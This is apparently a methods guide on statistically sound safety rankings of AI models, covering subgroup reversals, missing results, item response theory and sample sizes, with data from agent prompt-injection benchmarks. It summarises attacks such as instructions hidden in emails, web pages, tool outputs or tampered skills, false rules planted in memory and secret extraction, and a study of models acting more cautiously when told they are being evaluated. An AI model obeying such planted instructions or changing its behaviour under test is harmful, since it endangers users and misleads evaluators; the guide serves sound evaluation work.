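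If the models have subgroups in common but not individual prompts, the evaluator can standardize the scores by applying the same weights to every model's subgroup rates. With equal weights, A scores (95% + 60%)/2 = 77.5% and B scores (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%. Any other common weights would also put A ahead, because A leads in both subgroups. If each model led in a different subgroup, the ranking could depend on the weights.

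In a simulation where the correct scores were known, Huang (2026), *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that standardization reduced the average error from 1.84 to 1.28 percentage points. But equalizing the weights does not make small differences trustworthy. Huang also compared all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding ability rather than safety. Only five pairs had a stable order, and the order of one depended on the weights. For the other 39, the difference was too small or too uncertain to tell which agent was better.

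Standardization works less well when a subgroup contains few prompts, because a rate based on four responses may get the same weight as one based on 400. It also cannot correct for differences in difficulty within a subgroup.

A third option is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which compares the models within each subgroup and then combines the comparisons. In subgroup k, let A refuse uₖ prompts and fail to refuse vₖ, and let B refuse xₖ and fail to refuse yₖ. If Nₖ is the total of these four counts, the combined odds ratio is

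(Σₖ uₖyₖ/Nₖ) / (Σₖ vₖxₖ/Nₖ).

A value above 1 means that A has higher odds of refusing. In the constructed test, Nₖ is 1,000 in both subgroups:

- Overt requests: uₖyₖ/Nₖ = 190 × 80/1,000 = 15.2, and vₖxₖ/Nₖ = 10 × 720/1,000 = 7.2
- Disguised requests: uₖyₖ/Nₖ = 480 × 100/1,000 = 48, and vₖxₖ/Nₖ = 320 × 100/1,000 = 32

The result is 63.2/39.2, or about 1.6, which correctly favours A. The totals alone give (670 × 180)/(330 × 820), or about 0.45, which favours B.

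This method works well with many small subgroups. The evaluator does not have to choose weights, but the formula still sets them, and they depend on how many prompts each model happened to receive. A single odds ratio can also hide a crossing, where each model does better in some subgroups.

The most serious problem for all three repairs is a subgroup in which one model has no prompts. Suppose B had received no disguised requests. Restricting the comparison to shared prompts would remove that subgroup, and standardization would require a refusal rate for B that does not exist. The Mantel-Haenszel formula would still give an answer, about 2.1, because both of its terms for disguised requests would be zero. An evaluator who saw only that number might not notice that it described overt requests alone.

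Huang calls such a comparison "unsupported". The evaluator can drop the subgroup and say that the ranking covers only the rest, or use a statistical model to estimate the missing rate, which adds assumptions. The evaluator can also calculate how much the missing rate could matter. With equal weights, B's score would be 45% if it refused no disguised requests and 95% if it refused them all. A's 77.5% lies between these limits, so the evaluator could not tell from the data which model was safer.

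### Put bounds on missing results

The same reasoning applies to individual missing prompts. In another constructed case, an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful prompts to each of two models. Model A's results are missing for 40 prompts, and it refuses 900 of the other 960. Model B refuses 915 of all 1,000.

Dropping the missing prompts gives A a rate of 93.75%, which is 2.25 points above B's 91.5%. But A's rate on all 1,000 prompts could be anywhere from 90% (900/1,000) to 94% (940/1,000). B's rate falls inside that range, so either model could rank higher.

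If a model has x recorded refusals on N intended prompts and m results are missing, its refusal rate on all N is between x/N and (x + m)/N. One model is certain to have the higher rate on these prompts only if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit.

Here A leads if it would have refused at least 16 of the 40 missing prompts. The missing prompts may be unusual, for instance if they were so long that the calls timed out, so A's refusal rate of nearly 94% on the others may not apply to them. Rerunning the 40 prompts is usually easier than defending a guess about them. The bounds cover only the missing results, so the evaluator still has to allow for sampling noise.

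Missing results can leave most of a published ranking unresolved. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that operate Android phones. In each of 142 tasks, the user made a harmless request, but an attacker had planted malicious instructions in content such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry. The published attack success rate excludes runs in which the agent never reached those instructions. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the possible range of that rate if every agent had reached them in all 142 tasks.

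| Agent | Tasks counted | Successful attacks | Published rate | Possible range over 142 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 130 | 87 | 66.9% | 61.3–69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 124 | 64 | 51.6% | 45.1–57.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 118 | 58 | 49.2% | 40.8–57.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 120 | 57 | 47.5% | 40.1–55.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 106 | 47 | 44.3% | 33.1–58.5% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 36 | 40.4% | 25.4–62.7% |

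Gemini-3-Pro must have a higher attack success rate than four of the other agents, because the lower limit on its rate is above the upper limits on theirs. The order of every other pair is unresolved. MAI-UI-8B has the lowest published rate, but 53 of its tasks are missing, so it could rank anywhere from safest to least safe.

Chen and colleagues warn that the two specialized phone agents, GUI-Owl and MAI-UI, have low rates largely because they cannot carry out tasks. But the published rate already excludes runs that failed before reaching the attack. Those failures can make an agent look safer only if the attacks it missed would have succeeded more often than the ones it reached. This is possible, but it cannot be determined from the overall counts.

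The lower limits are also the attack's success rates across all 142 tasks. These rates have no missing data, because an agent that never saw the malicious instructions did not follow them. They rank the agents in the same order as the published ranking, but MAI-UI-8B's rate is only 25%. That figure is useful to someone deploying the agent as it is, though it may not predict the rate well for a more capable version that completes more of its tasks.

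### When the score counts only completed tasks

*SkillSafetyBench* shows how changing the denominator can change the ranking. Its agents receive harmless tasks, but someone has tampered with their skills (packages of instructions and supporting files) or other material they rely on. The main attack success rate covers all 155 cases. Jin and colleagues also report a conditional rate for only the cases where the agent fully completed the user's task, which number between 27 and 66 per agent.

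The table shows four of the nine agents, each combining a program (Codex or Claude Code) with a model. The last column gives the share of all 155 cases in which the agent completed the task and the attack also succeeded.

| Agent | Attack success, all cases | Attack success, completed tasks only | Both, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code + Opus-4.6 | 24 of 155 (15%) | 15 of 62 (24%) | 10% |
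| Codex + MiniMax-M2.7 | 52 of 155 (34%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 8% |
| Claude Code + MiniMax-M2.7 | 53 of 155 (34%) | 12 of 31 (39%) | 8% |
| Codex + GPT-5.5 | 65 of 155 (42%) | 23 of 66 (35%) | 15% |

In Codex, MiniMax-M2.7 looks safer than GPT-5.5 when all cases are counted, but less safe when only completed tasks are. This is a crossing rather than a strict reversal, because MiniMax still looks safer in the cases without a recorded full completion. Attacks succeeded against it in 40 of 128 of those cases (31%), compared with 42 of 89 (47%) for GPT-5.5.

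The two systems also completed different tasks. MiniMax's conditional rate is 9.6 points higher. Under Kitagawa's decomposition across the six risk domains, 8.0 of those points come from different rates within domains and only 1.6 from a different mix of domains. Those 8.0 points still cannot be attributed to behaviour with any confidence, because the systems may have completed easier or harder tasks within the same domain, and some domain rates are based on very few cases. MiniMax completed only two tasks in one domain.

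The conditional rate can be useful to a user who receives correctly completed work and wants to know how likely it is that an attack succeeded along the way. But ranking models by it is risky, because each model's abilities determine which cases count toward its rate.

*MMSkillRisk* (2026), another test of agents that rely on skills, keeps the denominator fixed. It counts the cases in which the attack and the user's task both succeed, then divides by all 108 cases. The last column of the table applies the same idea to *SkillSafetyBench*. Codex with MiniMax again looks safer than Codex with GPT-5.5, with a rate of 8% compared with 15%.

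A fixed denominator has a different weakness, since an agent that never completes a task gets a perfect score. This may be why both MiniMax systems do better than Claude Code with Opus-4.6 on this measure. They completed 17% and 20% of their tasks, while Opus completed 40% and had the lowest attack success rate on the other two measures. For a general safety ranking, the best starting point is the rate over all cases, reported alongside the task completion rate.

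### Strict reversals in published evaluations

A limited search of research papers found no strict reversal in a published safety ranking. The conditional rates in *SkillSafetyBench* seemed likely to contain one, because the agents completed different numbers of tasks in each domain, but no pair of agents shows a strict reversal across the six domains. This is only weak evidence that reversals are rare, partly because readers can detect one only if a publication gives each model's results by subgroup.

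Two papers mention Simpson's paradox, but neither describes a reversed safety ranking. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) studies whether training a model to be less biased towards one group affects its treatment of others. The combined results show no such effect, but the results for questions with ambiguous context are worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

Kadadekar tested whether measures of text quality can stand in for safety tests when models are quantized, meaning that their parameters are stored at lower precision to save memory. The study covers six models in different storage formats, for a total of 51 combinations. In each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rise and fall together in some models but move in opposite directions in others. For example, one measure of text quality correlates positively with refusal in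 three models and negatively in the other three.

Kadadekar calls this a "direct instance of Simpson's paradox", but a strict reversal would require the pooled trend to run against the trend in every model. These results rule that out because each pairing has at least one positive and one negative trend, so a pooled trend in either direction must agree with at least one model. The result is closer to a crossing, and even the individual trends are uncertain because each comes from only a few storage formats.

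The study's practical warning holds even without the paradox. One compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8.5 points on a measure of text quality while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 68 points. Refusal rates for nine other compressed versions fell by at least 11 points with little or no loss of quality, so a developer who checked only quality could have approved all ten.

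## Choose the categories and difficulty levels

When two models answer the same prompts, sorting those prompts into subgroups cannot produce a strict reversal. But an evaluator who has already seen the results can almost always choose subgroups that produce a crossing.

Suppose model A refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and model B refuses 850, including 30 that A fails to refuse. If we put those 30 prompts in their own subgroup, B leads there by 100% to 0%, while A leads by 93% to 85% on the other 970. We can create a subgroup that reverses the overall ranking whenever the trailing model does better on at least one prompt.

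Small labelling decisions can change which model leads in a category, much as selecting prompts that only one model refused would. Suppose A refuses 40 of 50 fraud prompts and B refuses 38. Three prompts about romance scams, which B refused and A did not, are in a separate category for manipulation. Moving them into fraud puts B ahead there, by 41 of 53 to 40. Readers would have no reason to object, because romance scams are a kind of fraud. An evaluator could also sort the prompts by topic, language and tone until one version shows a crossing, and with enough attempts one will appear by chance alone.

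The best protection is to write down the categories, and a rule for borderline prompts, before running the models. If it is too late for that, someone who has not seen the results can do the labelling. *RefusalBench* avoids the problem because the biological target named in each prompt determines the prompt's risk tier. A grouping that the evaluator thinks of only after seeing the results may still be worth investigating, but the evaluator needs to test it on new prompts.

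### Look at what each category contains

*SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on six attack types, with 100 cases of each. Each agent's instructions described tools such as email, file access and a lasting memory, and an AI judge decided whether the agent's response went along with the attacker's goal. The table shows attack success rates for three of the five models, without added protective instructions.

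| Attack type | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request from the user | 1% | 28% | 21% |
| Instructions hidden in a document or web page | 1% | 10% | 15% |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's output | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Planting false rules in the agent's memory | 9% | 45% | 57% |
| Extracting protected information | 41% | 44% | 57% |
| Ambiguous request that invites an unsafe action | 2% | 15% | 10% |
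| All cases | 9.0% | 23.8% | 27.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest rate of all five models on every attack type, so it ranks first under any weights. The order of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 depends on the weights, because GPT-5.5 does better on four types and GLM-5.1 on two, although GLM-5.1's leads of 7 and 5 cases in 100 could be noise.

Categories with the same failure rate can contain very different failures. Across the five models, memory-planting attacks and extraction attacks each succeeded 272 times in 500. A follow-up audit found evidence of harm, such as a disclosed secret or a false rule accepted into memory, in 251 of the successful memory-planting attacks but only 121 of the successful extraction attacks. One likely reason is that in 49 of the 100 extraction cases, by the researchers' rough count, the attacker asks about the agent's policies or architecture rather than for a particular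 secret. An evaluator who mainly cares about leaked secrets should put those cases in a separate category before running the test.

The six types also overlap, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. Some describe where an attack comes from and others describe the attacker's goal, so a web page with hidden instructions to reveal a password could belong to two of them. Giving each case a single label keeps the subgroups separate, but the evaluator needs a rule for choosing that label.

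### Split by what is settled before the model responds

Choosing a split in advance does not help if the split depends on something the models influence. In another constructed test, an automated attacker sends the same 1,000 harmful opening requests to two models. It gives up when a model refuses firmly and keeps going when the model engages. The evaluator decided beforehand to report short and long conversations separately, and counts how many of each end in a harmful answer.

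| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 18 of 900 (2%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Long conversations | 50 of 100 (50%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| All conversations | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) | 244 of 1,000 (24.4%) |

Model A has a higher harmful compliance rate than Model B in both short and long conversations, but a much lower rate overall. The overall rate ranks the two models correctly here. A's firm refusals ended most attacks early, and only the requests that got past those refusals led to long conversations. Splitting the results by conversation length therefore compares A's 100 most difficult cases with 600 more ordinary ones for B.

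This strict reversal is possible even though both models received the same requests, because one request can start a short conversation with A and a long one with B. Evaluators should therefore use subgroups that they can assign to every prompt before running any model, such as topic, wording or an expert's rating of difficulty. Conversation length, the number of turns reached and how engaged the user seemed don't qualify, because they depend partly on the model. Evaluators can use them to help explain why a model failed, but should not use them to decide which model ranks higher.

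In other cases, only the split ranks the models correctly. Suppose the figures in the first constructed test, where A refused a higher share of both the overt and the disguised requests but a lower share overall, came from a live service that sends long, elaborate prompts mostly to A. Disguised requests tend to be long and elaborate, so A receives more of them. Whether a request is disguised is then a confounder, a factor that is settled before either model sees the request and affects both which model receives it and how likely a refusal is. A's overall refusal rate is lower because the service sent it harder requests, so the evaluator should trust the split.

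Pearl's account explains why evaluators should sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of table. To find the effect of choosing one model over another, an evaluator should split the results by confounders but not by mediators, the factors through which the choice has its effect. Conversation length is a mediator in the test above because A's refusals kept conversations short, and short conversations rarely ended in harm.

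Using Simpson's own example, Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011) similarly argue in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* that the paradox disappears once the causal structure is explicit and knowledge of the subject guides the analysis. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, also treats the choice between the total and the split as a causal question and warns against settling it by statistical criteria.

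But Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding cannot explain every instance of the paradox. In the conversation example, both models received the same opening requests, so nothing confounds the totals, and the reversal comes from the split itself.

A third kind of factor, called a collider, is something that two other factors both influence. Meuleman, a statistician at the University of Geneva, advises generally adjusting for confounders but not for colliders, and taking care with mediators. User reports are a collider if people report both harmful answers and annoying refusals. Suppose models A and B each give 20 harmful answers in 1,000 conversations, and users report all of them. Users also report 20 annoying refusals by A and 180 by B. Among reported conversations, 50% of A's and 10% of B's contain harm, so B looks safer only because users report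 more of its refusals.

### Do not take difficulty from the models being compared

Difficulty levels can also depend on the models' responses, and this is easier to miss. Suppose two identical models, A and B, each refuse harmful prompts at random half the time. The evaluator labels a prompt "hard" if A failed to refuse it and "easy" otherwise. A then refuses 0% of the hard prompts and 100% of the easy ones, while B refuses about 50% of each. The results make A look better than B on easy prompts and worse on hard ones, even though the models are identical.

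Using both models' results to set difficulty levels treats the models equally but is still circular. Suppose the evaluator calls a prompt easy if both models refused it, hard if neither did, and medium if only one did. The models must then tie on the easy and hard prompts, so whichever model leads will seem to lead only because of the medium prompts.

A larger panel of models weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose every attack has an independent 50% chance of succeeding against each of eight identical models, and only the attacks that succeed against at least five of them are kept. On average, the kept attacks will have succeeded against each of the eight models 69% of the time. Against a ninth identical model that wasn't used in the selection, they will succeed 50% of the time.

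Evaluators can avoid this problem by estimating difficulty from models outside the comparison. If they have only a dozen models and want to compare them all, they can use the other ten to set the difficulty levels for each pair. Rerunning the compared models would remove the effect of luck, but if model A has a lasting weakness that other models do not share, the prompts that expose it would still count as hard because of A. Earlier versions of the compared models may share such weaknesses, so it is best to leave them out too.

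*SafeClawBench* mostly follows this remedy. Its difficulty levels come from a separate run of 2,125 attacks against up to eight models. An attack is "easy" if it succeeded against at least five models, "medium" if against two to four, "hard" if against one and "unsolved" if against none. These levels describe difficulty for the attacker, so an "easy" attack is a difficult test for the model.

Only one of the five models in the main comparison, Kimi K2.5, appears to be among the eight. But the eight also include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B, earlier relatives of the other four. Three of the eight come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so weaknesses particular to those companies' models influence the levels more. Tian and colleagues use the levels only to describe the attacks, not to rank models, so this doesn't affect their main results. Anyone who ranks the five models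 by difficulty level should recalculate the levels without Kimi, and preferably check whether removing the close relatives changes the order.

Difficulty is also closely linked to attack type. Of the 150 easy attacks, 123 are attempts to plant false rules in memory, compared with only 4 of the 779 unsolved attacks. Comparing models on the easy attacks would therefore mostly measure how well they protect their memory. To study difficulty separately, the evaluator would have to compare levels within one attack type, but most types have only a few easy attacks.

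Eight models also give only a rough estimate of an attack's difficulty. An attack that would succeed against half of all similar models has about a 36% chance of succeeding against at least five of eight chosen at random, and so being rated easy, and about a 60% chance of being rated medium.

The benchmark also has difficulty labels from its source material. They are separate from the levels calculated from model results, but they hardly distinguish between prompts. Of the 600 prompts in the main test, 477 are labelled hard and 10 easy. A useful expert rating would need to spread the prompts more evenly across difficulty levels. The evaluator could then check that rating against the results of models outside the comparison.

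### What a crossing says about the models

Difficulty levels taken from other models are useful only if the same prompts are difficult for the models being compared. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, makes this assumption explicit. It estimates the ability of each test-taker (here, a model) and the difficulty of each question (here, a prompt) together.

The simplest version is the Rasch model:

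P(success) = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. On a harmful prompt, success usually means refusing.

Suppose model A has an ability of 1 and model B has an ability of 0. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Prompt difficulty | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
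| −1 (easy) | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 0.5 (medium) | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 2 (hard) | 27% | 12% | 15 points |

The size of the gap changes, but A is always ahead. If a single ability determines performance on every prompt, and higher ability always makes success more likely, the more able model has the higher expected success rate in every subgroup the evaluator defines in advance.

This does not require the exact Rasch formula. The two-parameter model, a common extension, replaces θ − z with a(θ − z), where a is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates more able models from less able ones. The gap then varies more from prompt to prompt, but the expected order stays the same as long as a is positive.

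A crossing too large to be noise therefore means at least one assumption is wrong. The subgroups may measure different abilities, with A better at recognising disguised requests and B at handling questions about self-harm. Some prompts may favour one family of models, for example because its developer trained on similar ones. Success on some prompts may also become less likely as ability rises. This happens if the "ability" is really a tendency to refuse and the test includes harmless prompts, where success means answering.

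A lack of crossings is weaker evidence that one ability is enough. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks have substantial ceiling effects, meaning many models get nearly everything right. If two models each refuse 99% of the prompts in a category, that category will show little difference between them even if their abilities differ.

### Do safety benchmarks measure one ability?

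The largest test of this question so far suggests they do not. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then examined how those abilities were related across the 134 models with complete scores.

One common factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers use three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but are confident only that there are at least two. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), so a model's rank on one does little to predict its rank on the other.

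The results also show a strong trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relationship, but they used different harmless prompts and far fewer models. An evaluator should therefore expect many pairs of models to switch order between subgroups when harmful and harmless prompts are separated.

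Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether 25 well-chosen prompts could rank models in the same order as an average of several benchmarks. For the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the correlation between the two orders was 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score. But the reversed score rewards over-refusal, so the average with the higher correlation ranks models by strictness rather than safety.

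The categories people give benchmarks did not always match the factors. The paper lists five of the eight benchmarks as tests of refusing harm, but only three of them (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) fell under the refusal strictness factor. Do-Not-Answer shared a factor with the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, and AdvBench shared one with the medical benchmark Health-ORSC.

The third factor, which pairs AdvBench with Health-ORSC, could partly reflect the scoring method rather than a shared ability to handle contextual harm. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching phrases in the response. The researchers describe the factor names as summaries rather than validated concepts.

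The study estimated only one ability per benchmark, so it does not show whether categories within a benchmark, such as fraud and self-harm, measure different abilities. It also tested the Rasch model's assumption that all prompts in a benchmark have the same discrimination. A likelihood-ratio test rejected this assumption on all eight benchmarks, but BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored the Rasch model on seven. This disagreement matters for choosing the most informative prompts. It matters much less for interpreting a crossing, because unequal discrimination alone cannot reverse the expected order of the models.

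Discrimination is hard to estimate reliably even with this many models. The researchers split the models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values raised the figure to 68%. An evaluator with a dozen models should not rely on fine distinctions between individual prompts.

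An unusual pattern across difficulty levels can also mean that a model is behaving differently because it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They looked for models that failed easy prompts but passed difficult ones, using a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The method flagged 28 of 31 runs when the extra caution applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, but only 11 of 31 when it applied to every prompt, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks much like an ordinary strict one. The researchers did not test models trained to avoid detection.

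### Prompts that favour one model family

Two models can have the same overall ability and still differ in their chances on a particular prompt. If this difference follows groups of test-takers, such as model families, psychologists call it differential item functioning. In the Rasch model it adds a term:

P(success) = σ(θ − z + δ)

Here δ is how much easier the prompt is for that family than the model's ability would predict. Suppose model A has an ability of 0.5, model B has an ability of 0 and the prompt has a difficulty of 0. If δ is 0 for both families, A has a 62% chance of success and B has a 50% chance. If δ is 1 for B's family and 0 for A's, B's chance rises to 73% and B leads. A category with many such prompts would produce a crossing even though A is more able.

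*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* measures how much this matters for close rankings. All five of its benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and WinoGrande, test knowledge and reasoning, so its figures may not apply to safety tests. The method still applies to them and includes a good safeguard against circularity.

The researchers estimated how much easier each question was for some model families than for others, after adjusting for the models' abilities. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences and weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty. To avoid choosing questions based on the results of the models they were scoring, they split the models in half by owner, chose the questions using one half, scored the other, and then swapped the halves.

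On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the near-tied pairs from different families changed order under the new scoring. When the researchers instead kept a random half of the questions with the same mix, typically 19% did. On three other benchmarks, the new scoring also reversed clearly more pairs than random selection did, by 17 to 24 percentage points. On WinoGrande it did not, reversing 34% of pairs compared with 35% under random selection.

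Differences between families explain only part of these results, because near-tied models from the same family also changed order more often than under random selection, by about 10 points on the four affected benchmarks. No family gained on every benchmark, so the reversals do not show that the usual tests consistently favour one developer.

These questions may also be hard to recognise by reading them. Two AI annotators compared 250 questions that favoured certain families with 250 similar questions that did not. They found no type of content that reliably distinguished the two groups, although broad labels could have missed a subtler pattern. An evaluator who suspects that a category favours one family therefore needs results from several models in that family and in others.

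A clear difference between model families is not enough reason to drop a prompt. The researchers warn that the remaining questions do not make a better test and that their results do not justify removing the others. If one family often answers a certain kind of request dangerously, those prompts will show differential item functioning, and removing them would hide a safety problem. The evaluator has to judge whether the difference comes from something the test should measure, such as how a model handles disguised requests, or from something it should not, such as whether a developer trained the model on those exact prompts.

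## Separate real differences between subgroups from sampling noise

A crossing is evidence about two models only if it is larger than chance would produce. When categories are small, chance alone produces a crossing in almost every comparison.

Suppose model A's true refusal rate on harmful prompts is 88% in each of ten categories and model B's is 85%, so A is safer in every category. An evaluator draws an independent sample of 50 prompts per category for each model.

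The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For the gap between two independent rates a and b, each based on n prompts, it is

s = √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/n].

Here s is 6.8 points, more than twice A's true lead of 3 points. By the normal approximation, B leads in any given category about 33% of the time, and in at least one of the ten about 98% of the time (1 − 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). The approximation splits ties between the two models. If we count only outright leads for B, the figures are about 28% and 96%.

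The aggregate score is much more reliable in this case. With 500 prompts per model, its standard error is 2.2 points, and B comes out ahead only about 8% of the time. The evaluator would need about 1,700 prompts per category to have a 95% chance of seeing A ahead in all ten.

### How many prompts a category needs

Evaluators usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a real gap of a given size will turn out statistically significant. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs about

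n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/(a − b)²

prompts, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 90% from 85% takes 683 prompts per model in that one category. With 50 prompts the chance of detecting this gap is about 12%, and the test reaches 80% power only for a gap of about 22 points, such as 90% against 68%.

This formula assumes that each model gets its own prompts. If both models answer the same ones, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt, which usually takes fewer. In another constructed case, two models answer the same 200 harmful prompts:

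| | B refuses | B does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 168 | 12 |
| A does not refuse | 2 | 18 |

A refuses 90% of 200 prompts and B refuses 85% of the same prompts. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 14 prompts on which the models disagree. A alone refuses 12 of these and B alone refuses 2. If neither model were better, the 14 should split about evenly. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum, or (12 − 2)/√14 ≈ 2.7. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no true difference, is about 0.008. An exact binomial calculation is safer with so few disagreements, and it gives 0.013. Treating the same results as two separate samples gives 0.13.

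Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect about 27 prompts that only A refused and 17 that only B refused. The lead would still be 10 prompts, but the statistic would fall to 1.5, about the same as for separate samples.

The sample-size formula can account for this. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompt, the term in square brackets falls by 2ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]. With a correlation of 0.5, telling 90% from 85% takes 347 shared prompts instead of 683.

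*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two calculations on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the required number of prompts by a median factor of 2.15. The leaderboard tests knowledge and reasoning, so the reduction for safety prompts could be larger or smaller.

Some common power calculators return the sample size for an unpaired comparison, and users may try to adjust it for pairing by multiplying it by 1 − ρ. For three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala checked, this gives only half the number of prompts needed.

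To judge existing results, Kotawala divides the number of prompts in the benchmark by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. The ratio was below 1 for 11 of the 40 pairs, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. It was at least 1 for every pair more than 5 points apart.

A difference between two models can pass a significance test even when the benchmark has too few questions to detect a difference of that size reliably. On one task with 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 points. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, while an exact version gave 0.054. The benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect such a gap reliably.

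### Count prompts, not responses

Running each prompt several times increases the number of responses but not the number of prompts. For example, the 235 responses per model in each *RefusalBench* risk tier come from five runs of only 47 prompts. If a model always refuses a certain prompt, all five responses tell us no more about how it handles other prompts of that kind than the first did.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from testing only a sample of the possible questions. Repeating each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

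The loss of information depends on the correlation r between two responses to the same prompt. If N prompts each receive m responses, they are worth about

Nm/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent prompts. With 50 prompts, five responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the 250 responses are worth about 83 prompts. Even unlimited repetition would never make them worth more than 100.

The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps every response to each drawn prompt together, recalculates the gap between the models, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps is an approximate 95% confidence interval. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) recommends this kind of clustered bootstrap for estimating accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it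 for paraphrases, which, like repeated trials, are not independent.

The latter paper also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a 95% confidence interval built from it contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

Prompts on the same topic can be related too. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine neighbouring pairs of models in the top ten were unresolved. Allowing for correlation within the 14 subjects raised the number of unresolved pairs to six. One pair differed by 6.6 points overall, mostly because of a few subjects, and the adjustment raised the number of questions needed to resolve it from 432 to 13,621.

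This correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, so whether to make it depends on what the ranking is supposed to cover. An evaluator who cares only about a fixed list of harm categories, with fixed weights, can leave it out but still needs to allow for related prompts within each category.

### Match the test to the claim

Evaluators make three different claims about subgroups, and each needs its own test.

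An interaction test checks whether the gap between two models differs across subgroups. The test statistic is Σₖ ((dₖ − d̄)/sₖ)², where dₖ is the gap in subgroup k, sₖ is its standard error, and d̄ is the average of the gaps weighted by 1/sₖ². If the true gaps are all equal, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of subgroups.

A significant interaction may not affect the ranking. If A leads by 2 points in one category and 17 in another, A ranks first under any category weights, as long as they are the same for both models. Whether an interaction appears can also depend on how the evaluator measures the gap. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* discusses this problem for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose A refuses 98% of overt requests and 60% of disguised ones, while B refuses 96% and 43%. The gaps are 2 and 17 points, but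 the odds ratio is about 2 in both categories.

A crossing does not depend on this choice, because a model that leads in percentage points also leads in odds. The Gail-Simon test, published in 1985 for clinical trials, asks whether the gaps differ in sign. Its null hypothesis is that no crossing exists, so that one of the models is at least as good as the other in every subgroup. As SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* sets out, the statistic is

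Q = min(Σ over dₖ > 0 of (dₖ/sₖ)², Σ over dₖ < 0 of (dₖ/sₖ)²).

The first sum measures the evidence that the gap is positive somewhere, and the second measures the evidence that it is negative somewhere. Because Q is the smaller of the two, it is large only when both kinds of evidence are strong. The p-value is

p = Σₕ C(K − 1, h) × (½)ᴷ⁻¹ × P(χ²ₕ > Q), for h from 1 to K − 1.

Hudson and Shojaie (2020) explain in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions* that with two subgroups, the p-value is half the chi-square tail probability. The test then detects a crossing at the 5% level only if each model's lead in its own subgroup passes a one-sided 5% test.

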